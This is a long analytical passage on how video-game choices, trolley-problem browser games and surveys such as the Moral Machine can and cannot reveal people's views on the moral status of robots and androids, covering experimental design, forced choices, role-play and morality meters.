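| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | Not at all | +17.6 |
| Human-like body | No body | +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | Not at all | +12.2 |
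| Communicates in human language to a great extent | Not at all | +11.3 |
| Acts autonomously to a great extent | Not at all | +10.6 |
| Runs a complex program to a great extent | Not at all | +9.1 |
| Uses intelligence to a great extent | Somewhat | +8.4 |
| Robot-like body | No body | +6.6 |

The eleventh feature was the being's purpose. People picked beings made for entertainment 11.5 points less often than beings made for companionship.

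Expressing emotions is the most direct evidence of feeling in the table, and it ranks near the top. But some other results are hard to explain if people cared only about feeling. A cruel machine could suffer as much as a kind one, yet acting on moral judgments mattered about as much as expressing emotions. Cooperation mattered more than trying to avoid damage, even though avoiding damage looks more like a sign of pain. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and grant it moral consideration only if it shows good intentions. If that is right, players will show gentle, persecuted androids more mercy than they would if they considered only the androids' feelings.

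A human-like body was worth 9.3 points more than a robot-like one. Ladak and colleagues think it less likely that people took the body as a sign of a mind, because the descriptions also included more direct signs, such as emotional expression. When they asked 20 other people to explain their choices, almost half had chosen AIs whose features made them seem more human. *Detroit*'s androids have human bodies, faces and voices, so they get this advantage in every scene.

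Unlike fiction, Ladak and colleagues' descriptions said that a being "expresses emotions", not that it feels them, because some people think that AIs cannot feel. Participants had to judge from behaviour whether it had feelings, as they would with a real machine. They also had to pick one being from each pair even if they thought that harming either was fine, so the figures show which machines people rank higher, not how many people think that any machine matters.

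Names and backstories can affect how people treat much simpler machines. The robot ethics researcher Kate Darling let people watch hexbugs, small toy robots that scuttle like insects, and then asked them to smash one. *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) reports that people hesitated significantly more if the robot had a personal name or a backstory that gave it lifelike qualities. A name isn't evidence that a robot can feel, though a backstory could be if people believed it. Few participants can have thought that naming a toy made it able to suffer. They may have hesitated for the same reason that people don't like to throw away an old teddy bear.

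In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that some participants reported this kind of reaction. Each of the 201 participants watched one of three videos of people mistreating a robot. In one, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot. In the others, people laugh at, kick and push a two-legged robot or a humanoid one. Viewers of the two-legged and humanoid robots reported about 1.1 points more anger than viewers of the spider-like robot, on a measure that averaged 3.8.

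The videos showed different types of abuse as well as different robots. Pulling off legs seems worse than pushing, which should have made viewers of the spider angrier. But laughter can make abuse look more like bullying, and several viewers used that word. So we can't tell from the experiment how much of the anger was due to the robot's shape.

The written answers are more informative. "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings," wrote one viewer of the more human-like robots. A viewer of the spider called the treatment morally acceptable but "still felt hurt seeing it". In the formula, these people have a *p* near zero and a *w* well above zero. Players like them might spare an android in a game because shooting it would be unpleasant, while denying that a real one could be wronged. Others were concerned about the humans, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?"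 Some made their support for legal protection conditional: "If they become sentient then yes, there should be laws."

### When reacting to the description is the right response

A defender of game data could reply that choices ought to depend on the description, because whether a machine feels is a morally relevant fact, perhaps the most relevant one. Treating a machine in agony exactly like a toaster would be consistent, but not admirable. On this view, if people spare a feeling robot more often than an unfeeling one, that is a sign of construct validity, because their choices respond to whether the robot feels.

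This seems right, and it counts against some of the commentary on these experiments. *Caring About Robots* concludes that people will treat machines like people because the machines are "tricking our emotion-based ethical algorithms". But if a story gives a robot feelings, people can choose to spare it without being tricked. The participants in Nijssen and colleagues' second experiment may simply have accepted the premise and acted on it.

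But the reply defends only the measurement of conditional attitudes. It makes conclusions about real AI harder to draw, because people who respond correctly to whether a machine feels will treat a feeling machine differently from one they think has no feelings. Their kindness to Chloe therefore doesn't show how they would treat a chatbot. The reply also applies only when players respond to morally relevant cues. If they spared Chloe because of her face or the music, they were not responding to whether she could feel, even if that would have supported the same choice.

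An experiment could separate the two with four versions of a scene. In the invented results below, the "appealing" machine has a face, a name and sad music, and the "plain" one is a grey box with a serial number.

| | The script establishes that it feels | The script establishes that it does not feel |
|---|---|---|
| Appealing machine | 90% spare it | 70% spare it |
| Plain machine | 50% spare it | 30% spare it |

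Here, describing the machine as able to feel adds 20 points, and the other details add 40. A commercial game usually contains only the top left version, so its publisher would report 90%, and readers might attribute the whole figure to concern for machines that feel. Nijssen and colleagues used a similar design, varying both the robot's looks and its story, but their participants judged a written dilemma rather than playing a scene.

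However, it isn't always obvious which cues are relevant. A manufacturer can put a sad face on any robot, so the face of a robot in a shop is poor evidence that it is sad. On screen, writers usually show that a character is sad with cues such as a tear or a shaking voice, and a player who takes them that way has understood the story correctly. Researchers would therefore need to ask players what they thought the android felt, rather than assume that they ignored its face or were fooled by it.

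Coeckelbergh raises a deeper objection to the division, arguing that ethics is always relational and that language and appearance are important in moral reasoning. On a view like this, naming a robot might help to create a relationship that gives it moral standing, which would make the name relevant. The division can still hold if relevance depends on the criterion each respondent accepts. Researchers can ask people whether they think feelings, relationships or something else gives a machine moral status, and then check whether their choices follow the cues that matter by that criterion. But if a player's concern for Chloe comes from her part in a shared story, it is even weaker evidence of how the player regards machines with which they have no such history. It might be better evidence of how people regard a companion chatbot that they have named and talk to every night.

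### Does playing as an android change people's minds?

Stories might also shift categorical attitudes, changing players' views about real machines. Boch's doctoral thesis, *From Pixels to Principles* (2025), includes two experiments, conducted with colleagues, on whether playing *Detroit* has this effect.

In the first study, 35 students answered five questions from the game's own survey, played two of Kara's chapters and answered the questions again. "Yes" scored 2 points, "don't know" 1 and "no" 0. The average score on whether machines could one day develop consciousness rose from 1.06 to 1.29. Willingness to let an android look after one's children rose more, from 0.54 to 1.11. The answers about relationships with androids, robot surgery and technology as a threat did not change significantly.

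All the students played as Kara, but only 18 of them played a chapter in which she grapples with the question of machine consciousness. Boch and colleagues emphasise that belief in machine consciousness rose significantly only in this group, but the averages imply that both groups moved by about the same amount. The 18 students gained four points in total, from 18 to 22, and all 35 gained eight, from 37 to 45, so the other 17 must also have gained four. There is therefore no sign that the consciousness chapter made a difference. The study also had no group that played a different game or no game, so the rise could come from *Detroit*, from answering the same question twice, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

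All 50 participants in the second experiment first played Kara doing household chores. Half then played her rescuing Alice from her father, while the other half played her looking for shelter for the night. Those who played the rescue felt closer to Kara and were more open to androids as romantic partners. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in their views on how androids should be treated or how much autonomy they should have.

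Afterwards, the participants met an android in virtual reality and judged a case in which a man and an android struggle in the water after a shipwreck. The man pushes the android back and it drowns. Those who had played the rescue were no more likely than the others to call this a crime or murder. The researchers had assigned people with more experience of the game to the rescue, so the groups may have differed from the start. The android in virtual reality also looked much more mechanical than Kara, so any sympathy for her may not have extended to it. With 25 people in each group, a standard test would miss an effect of half a standard deviation more than half the time.

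## What a forced choice between lives can show

Some online dilemmas describe a machine much more briefly than *Detroit* or *Mass Effect* does. Neal Agarwal released the browser game *Absurd Trolley Problems* in July 2022, according to Know Your Meme's *Test Your Touch With Humanity In 'Absurd Trolley Problems' Browser Game* (2022). It consists of variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the eighteenth variation, the trolley is heading towards five robots, described only as sentient, and pulling the lever would kill one human instead.

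*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers with players' votes, which it listed as of 16 June 2025. Of 8,771,610 votes on the robots, 15% were for pulling the lever and 85% for doing nothing. In the game's first item, which has five people on one track and one on the other, 73% of 15,289,076 votes were for pulling.

The table of votes contains some slips. Its summary of the robot item omits the human, and it lists 84% of players as running over a cat to save five lobsters, which could mean that "yes" and "no" are swapped. They are almost certainly correct for the robot item, because otherwise 85% of players would have killed a human to save five robots, while only 73% killed one to save five humans.

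### How the game collects votes

Every player gets the same items in the same order and chooses between two buttons, "Pull the lever" and "Do nothing". There is no button for skipping an item or for saying that the two outcomes are equally bad. After each vote, the game shows what percentage of people agree and disagree with the player.

The fixed order makes the 73% and the 15% harder to compare, because everyone answers the opening item fresh but reaches the robot item after 17 other dilemmas, some of them jokes. By then, players have seen 17 times whether they sided with the majority, which may tempt some to guess the popular answer. The robot item has 57% as many votes as the opening one, so many people must have left in between. People can also play again, and the game sends a new vote each time.

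At the end, players see a "kill count". A robot adds one to it, as a human does, so doing nothing in the robot item adds five and pulling the lever adds one. A player who wants a low count would therefore kill the human. Agarwal counted lobsters the same way, so the scoring is presumably a joke and not a theory of moral status. Since the count appears only at the end, it probably affects few people on a first run, but Know Your Meme told readers they could aim for the highest count.

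Some players clearly weren't giving their moral views. In one item, the trolley will kill a man unless the player pulls the lever, and pulling it only makes a parcel arrive late. According to Ding and colleagues' table, 23% did nothing, and few of them can have believed that was right. Anyone trying to kill as many characters as possible would also do nothing about the robots, so joke answers probably add to the 85%.

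### Working out what a robot counts for

Suppose a human counts as 1 and a sentient robot counts as *r*. A player who only adds up harms will pull the lever, killing the human to save five robots, if *r* is above 0.2, because 5*r* is then greater than 1. If this player does nothing, *r* could be zero, but it could also be 0.1. A player with an *r* of 0.1 thinks a robot matters a tenth as much as a human, which is a substantial moral status, and would kill the human to save eleven robots.

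Many players don't simply add up harms. In the opening item, adding them up favours pulling the lever by five to one, yet 27% did nothing. When the other track had four people on it, 32% did nothing. Some of these players were probably joking, but others refuse to kill anyone. When the game was discussed on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter said of the lobsters and the cat, "I chose not to act", and complained that the statistics recorded this as a preference. Another objected to the kill count because, when a player does nothing, "you did not kill anyone. The trolley did." A player who thinks this way would let the five robots die even if *r* were 1.

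Let *k* be a player's reluctance to kill, measured in human lives. The player pulls the lever only if doing so saves more than *k* lives on balance.

| Trolley is heading towards | Pulling kills | Player pulls if | Share who pulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | One human | 4 > *k* | 73% |
| Five humans | Four humans | 1 > *k* | 68% |
| Five robots | One human | 5*r* − 1 > *k* | 15% |

Comparing the robot item with the opening item reveals little. A player with a *k* of 3.9 and an *r* of 0.9 would pull the lever for five humans but not for five robots, despite thinking that robots matter almost as much as people. The item with four people is more useful because anyone who kills four people to save five has a *k* below 1. If they then do not pull the lever for the five robots, 5*r* − 1 must be below 1, so *r* is below 0.4.

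If the same people had voted on both items, at least 53% of them (68% minus 15%) would have pulled the lever for the humans but not for the robots. But the item with four people had 14.6 million votes, and the voters who left before the robot item may have been unusual. About 4.7 million of those votes were for doing nothing. If everyone voted once and everyone who chose to do nothing kept playing, that group would be 53% of the voters on the robot item, and the other 47% would have killed four people to save five. Even then, at least 32% of the voters on the robot item (47% minus 15%) must have pulled the lever for the humans but not for the robots.

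If players answered sincerely and weighed lives roughly as the model assumes, the totals imply that at least 32% of them count a sentient robot as less than 0.4 of a human, and the true share is probably over half. But the totals do not show how many players think a sentient robot counts for nothing. Players who sincerely pulled the lever must have an *r* above 0.2, but the rest could have an *r* of zero or slightly more, so the share who grant sentient robots some moral status could be anything from 15% to 100%.

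Even the limit of 0.4 holds only if players are equally reluctant to kill in every item. Some people may believe it is acceptable to kill a human to save other humans but never to save anything else. They would let the five robots die however much they thought robots mattered. Similarly, someone who would not kill a stranger to save five chimpanzees might still think chimpanzees matter a great deal.

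Swapping the tracks would separate some of these explanations. The commenter who chose not to act noted that the cat would have died if the animals had been the other way round. If the trolley were instead heading towards the human, and pulling the lever would destroy five robots, players with a low *r* would pull it, but players who refuse to intervene would still do nothing. Agarwal's game doesn't include this version.

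### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, varies what happens if nobody intervenes. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by its visitors in *The Moral Machine experiment*. In each dilemma, a car's brakes fail and it will kill one of two groups, each with one to five characters. Visitors see a picture of both outcomes and click on the one they prefer.

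The possible victims are all humans or pets, so the experiment provides evidence about the method but none about the moral status of machines.

The dilemmas cover nine attributes: species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. Visitors face 13 dilemmas in a session. Two focus on each of the first six attributes, and one is completely random. The website randomises the other three attributes in every dilemma, so in a dilemma about age, for example, the young characters are sometimes in the car's path and sometimes not. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so visitors almost never see the same one twice.

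Randomisation makes it possible to isolate the effect of one attribute. Awad and colleagues calculated the average marginal component effect, which for age is

share of young characters spared − share of elderly characters spared,

averaged over all the other attributes. Young characters are as likely as elderly ones to be passengers, to cross illegally or to be in the car's path, so none of these can explain the difference.

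The effect for age was 0.49. When a dilemma sets young characters against elderly ones, the car always spares one group, so the two shares add up to 1. This means visitors spared the young about 75% of the time and the elderly about 25%. The other two of the three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more characters over fewer. Visitors had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. In a separate comparison of single characters, a girl was 15 percentage points more likely to survive than an adult.

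An average effect does not show how many people hold a preference. An effect of 0.49 could come from a population in which about 75% always spare the young and 25% always spare the elderly, or from one in which 49% always spare the young and 51% ignore age, sparing the young half the time. Most people in the second population think age shouldn't matter, but the website would show the same strong preference for the young.

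### Adding an option for equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people would rather treat two groups equally than choose which one a self-driving car should kill. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. About half had to choose between the two groups, for example men or women. The rest could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

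Of those who had to choose, 87.7% saved women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two versions at random, so the groups should have held much the same views. Nearly everyone who saved women in the forced version would therefore have chosen equal treatment if it had been offered. People did not pick at random in the forced version, so the 87.7% does reflect a preference, but not one for cars that discriminate by gender.

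Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white victims. The results might reveal racial bias, but they would not show that people want self-driving cars that discriminate by race.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's options. The options that favoured one group included the word "kill", but the equal-treatment option did not. That option could just as accurately have said that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people, which sounds much worse. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues pointed out that this wording lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions.

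The reply also argues that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. That would be true if nearly all visitors had ignored age, but if only half had, the effect could still have been about 0.49, as in the example above.

The better evidence in the reply comes from sliders that the Moral Machine offered after the 13 dilemmas. Visitors could set one for each attribute, and the midpoint meant that the attribute shouldn't matter. Among 585,531 visitors, the midpoint was the most common answer for gender, fitness, social status, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, but not for species, number of lives, age or obeying the law. The sliders clearly contradicted the choices only on social status, where visitors had tended to save high-status characters but most often said that status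 shouldn't matter.

However, each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the 13 choices. Over 99% of these visitors moved at least one slider, but a slider's starting point may still have influenced where they left it. They had also just spent several minutes choosing between old and young people, and may have wanted to seem consistent with those choices.

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argued that "equal treatment" is too vague because it doesn't specify what the car should do. They gave 102 people an impartial option that specified an action. Depending on the version, the car would stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The wording affected support for impartiality on age but had little effect on support for impartiality on gender.

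| Wording of the impartial option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups' lives equally (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole decline. Still, Bigman and Gray seem right about gender, but neither side has established what most people want on age.

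This dispute may matter less for machines than it first appears. Bigman and Gray didn't ask whether cars should treat humans and animals equally, and on the sliders most visitors moved away from equality between humans and pets. Many people might likewise reject equality between humans and robots even if a website offered it. Offering that option would probably change the results more for choices between two robots, or between a robot and an animal. Paulo and colleagues found that staying on course was the most popular impartial rule, chosen 76% of the time, so some players who press "Do nothing" in a trolley problem may be trying not to rank the victims.

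### Protest answers and assumptions about the law

Some people reject the dilemma itself. In *Surprising judgments about robot drivers*, Danielson (2015) asked participants whether a robot controlling a train should divert it from five people to one. They could answer yes, no or neutral, and had to write a reason or pick one that someone else had written. As in the Moral Machine, the robot made the decision and was not a possible victim.

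Only 37% said yes, compared with about 90% in another researcher's earlier study, where the decision-maker was human. Slightly more chose neutral than yes. The neutral option explains only part of the difference, because among people who answered yes or no, 59% said yes. The written reasons explain more. Many participants insisted that the robot should stop the train, although the scenario ruled this out, and some blamed whoever ran the railway. Others blamed the people on the track, and one popular reason for saying no was that the five "deserved to die" for walking there.

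Danielson called some of these answers protest "votes". They make it hard to treat yes as concern for the greatest number and no as respect for individual rights. A no could mean that killing one person to save five is wrong, that a competent engineer would have prevented the accident, or that the five were foolish. Yes answers were ambiguous too. In a version with a human bystander, 36 of 73 participants supported a yes on the grounds that the bystander could shout a warning to the one person on the side track, which avoids the dilemma instead of accepting the death.

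The survey wasn't representative, and participants could see other people's reasons before answering, so a few persuasive comments may have attracted many votes. The percentages are less reliable than the finding that people give the same answer for very different reasons. *Absurd Trolley Problems* doesn't ask for reasons, and a player who objects to the robot item can only press one of the two buttons or leave.

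Players may also bring their own assumptions about the law. Several commenters on Hacker News said they had thought about legal liability, although the game doesn't mention it. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019), Huang tested whether information about the law changes moral judgments. In the scenario, a driverless car swerves to avoid a falling tree and is about to hit two cyclists. It crashes into a ditch instead, which saves them but seriously injures its passenger. Huang randomly assigned 952 US adults to be told that the law required the car to protect its passengers, that the law required it to minimise casualties, or that there was no law on the matter.

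| What people read about the law | Sacrifice morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| Minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| No law | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

The share who thought Charlie had to sacrifice the passenger was 14 percentage points higher when the law favoured minimising casualties than when it favoured passengers. Huang acknowledges that some participants may have guessed the study's purpose, since they had to pass a comprehension question about the law before giving their judgment. But the law didn't decide most people's answers. Under every version, more people thought the sacrifice was required than thought it was prohibited.

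The robot item may be especially open to this kind of influence. Killing a human is normally a serious crime, whereas destroying a robot is at most property damage. Players who assume these laws apply in the game have a reason to spare the human that doesn't depend on whether robots have moral status. If players were told that the law protected sentient robots as it protects people, more of them might pull the lever, though Huang's experiment doesn't show how many.

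In Huang's table, the most common answer in every version was that the sacrifice was permissible but not required. A choice between two buttons leaves out this answer. If Huang's participants had been playing a trolley game, it would have recorded about half of them as favouring one option when they thought both were acceptable.

### Rankings and thresholds

A forced choice shows how people rank two things, but not whether either one matters morally for its own sake. If a website made visitors choose between destroying a toaster and destroying a kettle, 70% might save the kettle, but nobody would conclude that kettles have moral status. Nor does anyone conclude that adults lack moral status because Moral Machine visitors spared girls more often.

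The 85% who let the robots die did not necessarily think that robots don't matter morally. Moral Machine visitors strongly preferred saving humans over pets, but many people who would save a stranger before a dog also think it is wrong to hurt dogs, and players could think the same about sentient robots. Ladak and colleagues' conjoint experiment on artificial beings has the same limitation.

To locate the threshold, researchers could ask players to choose between a machine and something that clearly has no moral status. They could adapt the item about the late parcel so that the trolley heads towards a sentient robot that nobody owns or wants. Players who think the robot matters more than a slight delay should pull the lever. Some might pull it for other reasons, such as a dislike of waste, so a second group should see the same robot described as unable to feel anything. If 80% saved the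 sentient robot and 50% saved the other one, sentience would account for 30 percentage points. A third button should let players say that what happens to the robot makes no moral difference, so that those who believe this don't have to choose at random.

Researchers could also vary the number of robots. A player who only adds up harms and has an *r* of 0.1 would sacrifice one human to save eleven robots but not nine. With an *r* of 0.001, the same player would do so only to save more than a thousand. Asking different people about five, fifty and five thousand robots would therefore help to distinguish players who think a robot matters a little from those who think it hardly matters at all. Players who would not kill a human to save any number of robots would still give the same answers as players with an *r* of zero, so the study would need the parcel item as well.

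## Whether players choose as themselves

Better questions help only if players answer them as themselves. A game casts the player as someone else, and players who spare Chloe may do so for different reasons. One would never shoot a defenceless being. Another thinks that Connor is starting to doubt his orders and would refuse. A third likes to be braver and kinder in games than in daily life. A fourth wants to see how the story continues if Chloe is spared, and a fifth wants Hank's approval. In the model of a recorded choice, only the first player's decision comes mainly from *a*, the player's attitude. The other decisions depend heavily on *r*, the influence of role and rewards.

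Players who choose as an idealised version of themselves are the hardest to classify. *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames* (Formosa, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work by Consalvo and colleagues in which players took on a moral persona and chose the "good" path. Such choices still reflect what players think a good person would do. If we want to know whether people believe that a feeling machine would matter morally, this may be as useful as knowing how they would behave. But the choices probably overstate people's willingness to give up money or comfort for such a machine.

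### What players report about themselves

In *You're Just Gonna Be Nice*, Lange (2014) surveyed 1,067 gamers about games that offer a good and an evil path. Among those who usually play such a game only once, 59% said they played a good character, 5% said they played an evil one, and most of the rest decided case by case. Almost two thirds always or usually tried to do what they would do in real life.

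Those who played more than once behaved differently on each run. On the first run, 63% played as good and 9% as evil, and 80% said they always or usually followed their real morality. On the second, 49% played as evil, 35% as neutral and 16% as good. One respondent planned to play first as the "lawful good hero" and then as the "chaotic evil backstabber".

These answers allow a rough estimate of how much replays distort a total. About 60 of every 100 respondents replayed. If each of them played exactly twice, 7% of first playthroughs would be evil, compared with 23% of all playthroughs. Counting replays would therefore roughly triple the evil share, even though the players' morals had not changed.

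Men who switched from a male character to a female one for their second run were also more likely to play that run as evil (65% of 63 men) than men who kept a male character (44% of 166). Perhaps players find it easier to misbehave as a character less like themselves. But players who wanted the second run to be as different as possible would change both the character's gender and its morals, so the switch in gender may not have caused the evil play.

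Lange recruited through Twitter, Reddit and a games blog, and 88% of the respondents were male. Only 1% said they didn't finish their games, which is far from typical. The respondents may also have overstated how closely their choices followed their own morals, since few people like to describe themselves as cruel.

Formosa and colleagues interviewed 25 students who had just played *The Great Fire*, a text-based game the researchers had built, and asked them to explain each choice. They then sorted the reasons into themes. The table gives some of the most relevant themes, with percentages that are shares of all the coded reasons, not of players.

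| Reason for a choice | Share of coded reasons | Groups that mentioned it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| A moral principle or standard | 11.5% | 12 |
| Good consequences, such as saving more lives | 9.5% | 13 |
| Benefit to the player or the character | 8.4% | 13 |
| What the player would do in real life | 7.1% | 11 |
| Liking or knowing a character | 4.9% | 11 |
| Curiosity about the plot | 4.8% | 12 |
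| Staying in character | 3.7% | 11 |
| Not caring, for instance because it is only a game | 3.0% | 11 |

Moral reasons of all kinds made up 39% of the total, and reasons based on the story or the character made up 8%. This supports the view that most players take the choices seriously. But almost every group mentioned every motive in the table, so players don't divide neatly into types. One student stole an old man's money because "the story might kind of be boring" otherwise, and the same student may well have made the next choice on principle. The interviewers also asked specifically about the story and the character, which may have prompted some of the reasons in that 8%.

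### Do people with different morals choose differently?

Players' own accounts can't establish whether they choose as themselves, because a decent person, a person playing a hero and a person imagining a better self will usually all pick the kind option. If players do choose as themselves, people with different values should make different choices. Hodge, Taylor and McAlaney (2019) tested this in *(A)morally Demanding Game?*. They also cite Weaver and Lewis (2012), who suggested that choices in games mirror morality in real life.

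Hodge and colleagues recruited 115 students and analysed data from 101. The students filled in a questionnaire on six moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. They then played a game the researchers had designed to avoid the rewards and other biases of commercial games. In each of six rooms, a character presented a dilemma about one of the values, which the player could uphold or violate. If players choose as themselves, those who rank loyalty highest should be the most likely to uphold it in the loyalty room.

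Students' choices in the matching rooms were not significantly linked to the values they ranked highest or lowest. But in four of the rooms, so few students violated the value (two for fairness, four for care, four for liberty and nine for sanctity) that even a strong link would have been hard to detect. The loyalty and authority rooms were a better test, because about a third of students violated each value, and there was no significant link there either. However, a test with 101 people would miss a correlation of 0.2 about half the time.

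One sign of a link was that students who scored a point higher on the six-point care scale upheld about 0.4 more of the six values in the game. But the six questionnaire scores together explained only about 5% of the variation in choices, and their combined effect was not statistically significant.

Gaming habits predicted choices much better, explaining about 30% of the variation. Students who said they usually played evil characters violated about one more value than comparable students who didn't. Hodge and colleagues suggest that players were following their preferences or strategies for games rather than their real-life morals. This is plausible, but the researchers asked whether students usually played good, neutral or evil characters only after the game, and students who had just been cruel may have been more likely to say they usually play that way. A liking for evil characters could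 also partly reflect a person's morals.

I would count this as weak evidence against the idea that players bring their own values.

A player who always plays villains may shoot Chloe whatever they think of androids, so researchers studying such scenes should ask players how they usually play.

### Giving players a good or bad character

Holl and Melzer tried to change the player's role directly in their laboratory experiment with *Detroit*. After a training chapter, 39 participants read a description of their character as moral, 42 read a description of the character as immoral, and 20 read nothing. All then played the same three chapters. If people were playing the character they had read about, those given the immoral description should have made harsher choices.

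The moral option accounted for 69.9% of choices in the first group, 69.7% in the second and 67.5% in the third, and the groups didn't differ significantly on any of the 13 decisions. The margin of error on the difference between the two larger groups is about seven percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

*Kill or Spare*, a published abstract on the experiment, reports that players generally preferred to act morally regardless of the framing, which fits the idea that they chose as themselves. But Holl and Melzer also describe the texts as unsuccessful in changing behaviour, and the texts may have been too weak. Participants read a character sheet and then spent about 45 minutes with the character as Quantic Dream had written him. The experiment therefore shows that a label has little effect, but leaves open whether the role affects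 choices. A stronger test would present the same android to players who had spent an hour playing as its hunter or its friend.

Players made moral choices more often under time pressure, which may also suggest that they were choosing as themselves. With only a few seconds to decide, they have little time to work out which option brings a reward or what the character would do, so their kindness is more likely to be a first reaction. In the game that Hodge and colleagues built, faster players also upheld slightly more values. But in the *Detroit* experiment, how long people took over untimed decisions was related to their choice in only two of five cases. A first reaction to a frightened face may also reveal less about a player's view of machines than a slower decision would.

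### Morality meters

Some games, such as *The Great Fire*, rate the player's choices on a morality meter, a scale from good to evil. The player is Frankie, an usher in a small-town Australian cinema in the 1940s. A psychopath draws Frankie into life-or-death situations. Seven of the main choices are labelled good or evil, each worth 15 points. In one version the labels match what most people would expect, so kicking a harmless dog is evil, and in another they are reversed.

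The researchers also had 42 students play without a meter. According to Formosa and colleagues, most students picked the expected option on every choice but one, where they split evenly over whether to kill their boss to save three strangers. Ryan (2023) similarly summarises the results without feedback, saying that players tend not to steal or cause needless harm, and tend to save more lives over fewer.

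The abstract in Science in Public's press release *How good or evil are you when gaming?* reports that adding a morality meter made little difference to straightforward choices but could change ambiguous ones. A meter that called obviously immoral acts good influenced players less than one that mostly matched their expectations. Kotaku Australia reports a swing of up to 20% in dilemmas such as the trolley problem.

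The interviews help explain this. Of players' comments about the sensible meter, 33% treated it as a moral guide and 19% as a score. For the reversed meter, the figures were 12% and 42%. Players who treated the meter as a score didn't all aim for the highest total. Some wanted to stay neutral or see what would happen if they became completely evil. At least one student did follow the reversed meter all the way and gave it as the reason for kicking the dog.

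Thwaites (2023), in *Good vs evil*, a university article on the research, writes that about 10% of people "will do anything to win". Malcolm Ryan, quoted in the same article, makes a narrower claim. Discussing whether players steal money when the meter marks it as good, he said that about 10% will always steal anyway. Someone who steals when the meter marks it as evil gives up points, so they can't be trying to win on the meter. They may want the money for Frankie, or a less boring story. The 10% is better read as a rough estimate of how many players will take a clearly bad option whatever the feedback.

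These results matter more for choices about machines than for choices about stolen wallets, because most people already have a firm view about stealing, but many have never thought about whether a machine could have moral status. A meter influences players most when they are unsure. A player who can't decide between the geth and their makers may go with whichever option the game seems to present as right. *Mass Effect* also gives players a reason to be consistent. Some of Lange's respondents complained that taking a middle path locked them out of the dialogue options with the best outcomes. A player who has been heroic for 30 hours may therefore pick the heroic option to get later rewards. *Detroit* gives similar feedback when Hank approves or disapproves of Connor's actions.

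### "It's only a game" and attachment to androids

Moral disengagement means setting aside your moral standards, or avoiding responsibility, so that you can do something without feeling bad about it. In games, the simplest way to do this is to remember that the characters aren't real. One of Lange's respondents wrote that decisions in a game "have no impact on my life", and 31% of the sample had never felt guilty about anything they did in a game. But 43% had refused to do something in a game because it was too vile.

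In the interviews about *The Great Fire*, forms of disengagement made up 17% of the reasons players gave. Only a small part of this was carefree play, and players more often made excuses. One who took a sleeping man's money reasoned that "you shouldn't sleep with this money out". A player who needs an excuse presumably still thinks stealing is wrong, so the excuse is better evidence of their morals than the choice.

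When a player harms an android, a log of choices doesn't show whether the player's excuse was that the android is only a machine or that it is only a character. Shooting Chloe expresses a view about the moral status of machines only in the first case. A player who shoots her because she is only a character might have shot a human in the same scene.

Attachment to characters can have the opposite effect. In *The Great Fire*, many players liked their boss, and some gave this as a reason for not sacrificing him to save three strangers. Some were willing to trip and rob an unpleasant teenager but not to take money from a man they felt sorry for, even though robbing the teenager required violence. If liking a character can lead players to let three strangers die, it can also lead a player who thinks machines don't matter to spare an android.

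In *Detroit*, players may also become attached to the android they control. Someone who has spent hours keeping Kara alive may side with androids as they would with their own team. However, there is little evidence that attachment to an avatar makes people kinder. In the study by Hodge and colleagues, students who felt more empathy during the game upheld more values, but those who felt more attached to their avatar did not. The students' average attachment was only 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is unsurprising after about four minutes in a game with little story. The result may not apply to *Detroit*, where players have far longer to become attached to Kara.

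The two influences can also cancel out. Suppose that 60 of 100 players believe an android would matter morally. Ten of those 60 shoot it because it's only a game, and ten of the other 40 spare it because they have grown fond of it. The share of players who spare the android is then 60%, the same as the share of believers, although a fifth of the players acted against their own view.

### Which choices reveal most about the player

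A choice is most informative about the player when it is made on a first playthrough, the game shows no meter tracking choices, the options carry equal rewards, and the player's reason is recorded. Few existing datasets meet all four conditions, but researchers can check each one separately.

The best source on first playthroughs would be the studios' logs, if these link choices to accounts and dates. Quantic Dream and BioWare could then publish totals that count only each account's first run. Without the logs, researchers can ask players what they did the first time, as Lagrange did in the questionnaire for fans of *Detroit*, or watch recordings that players post of their first run. Recordings don't rely on players' memories, but players may make choices to please their viewers.

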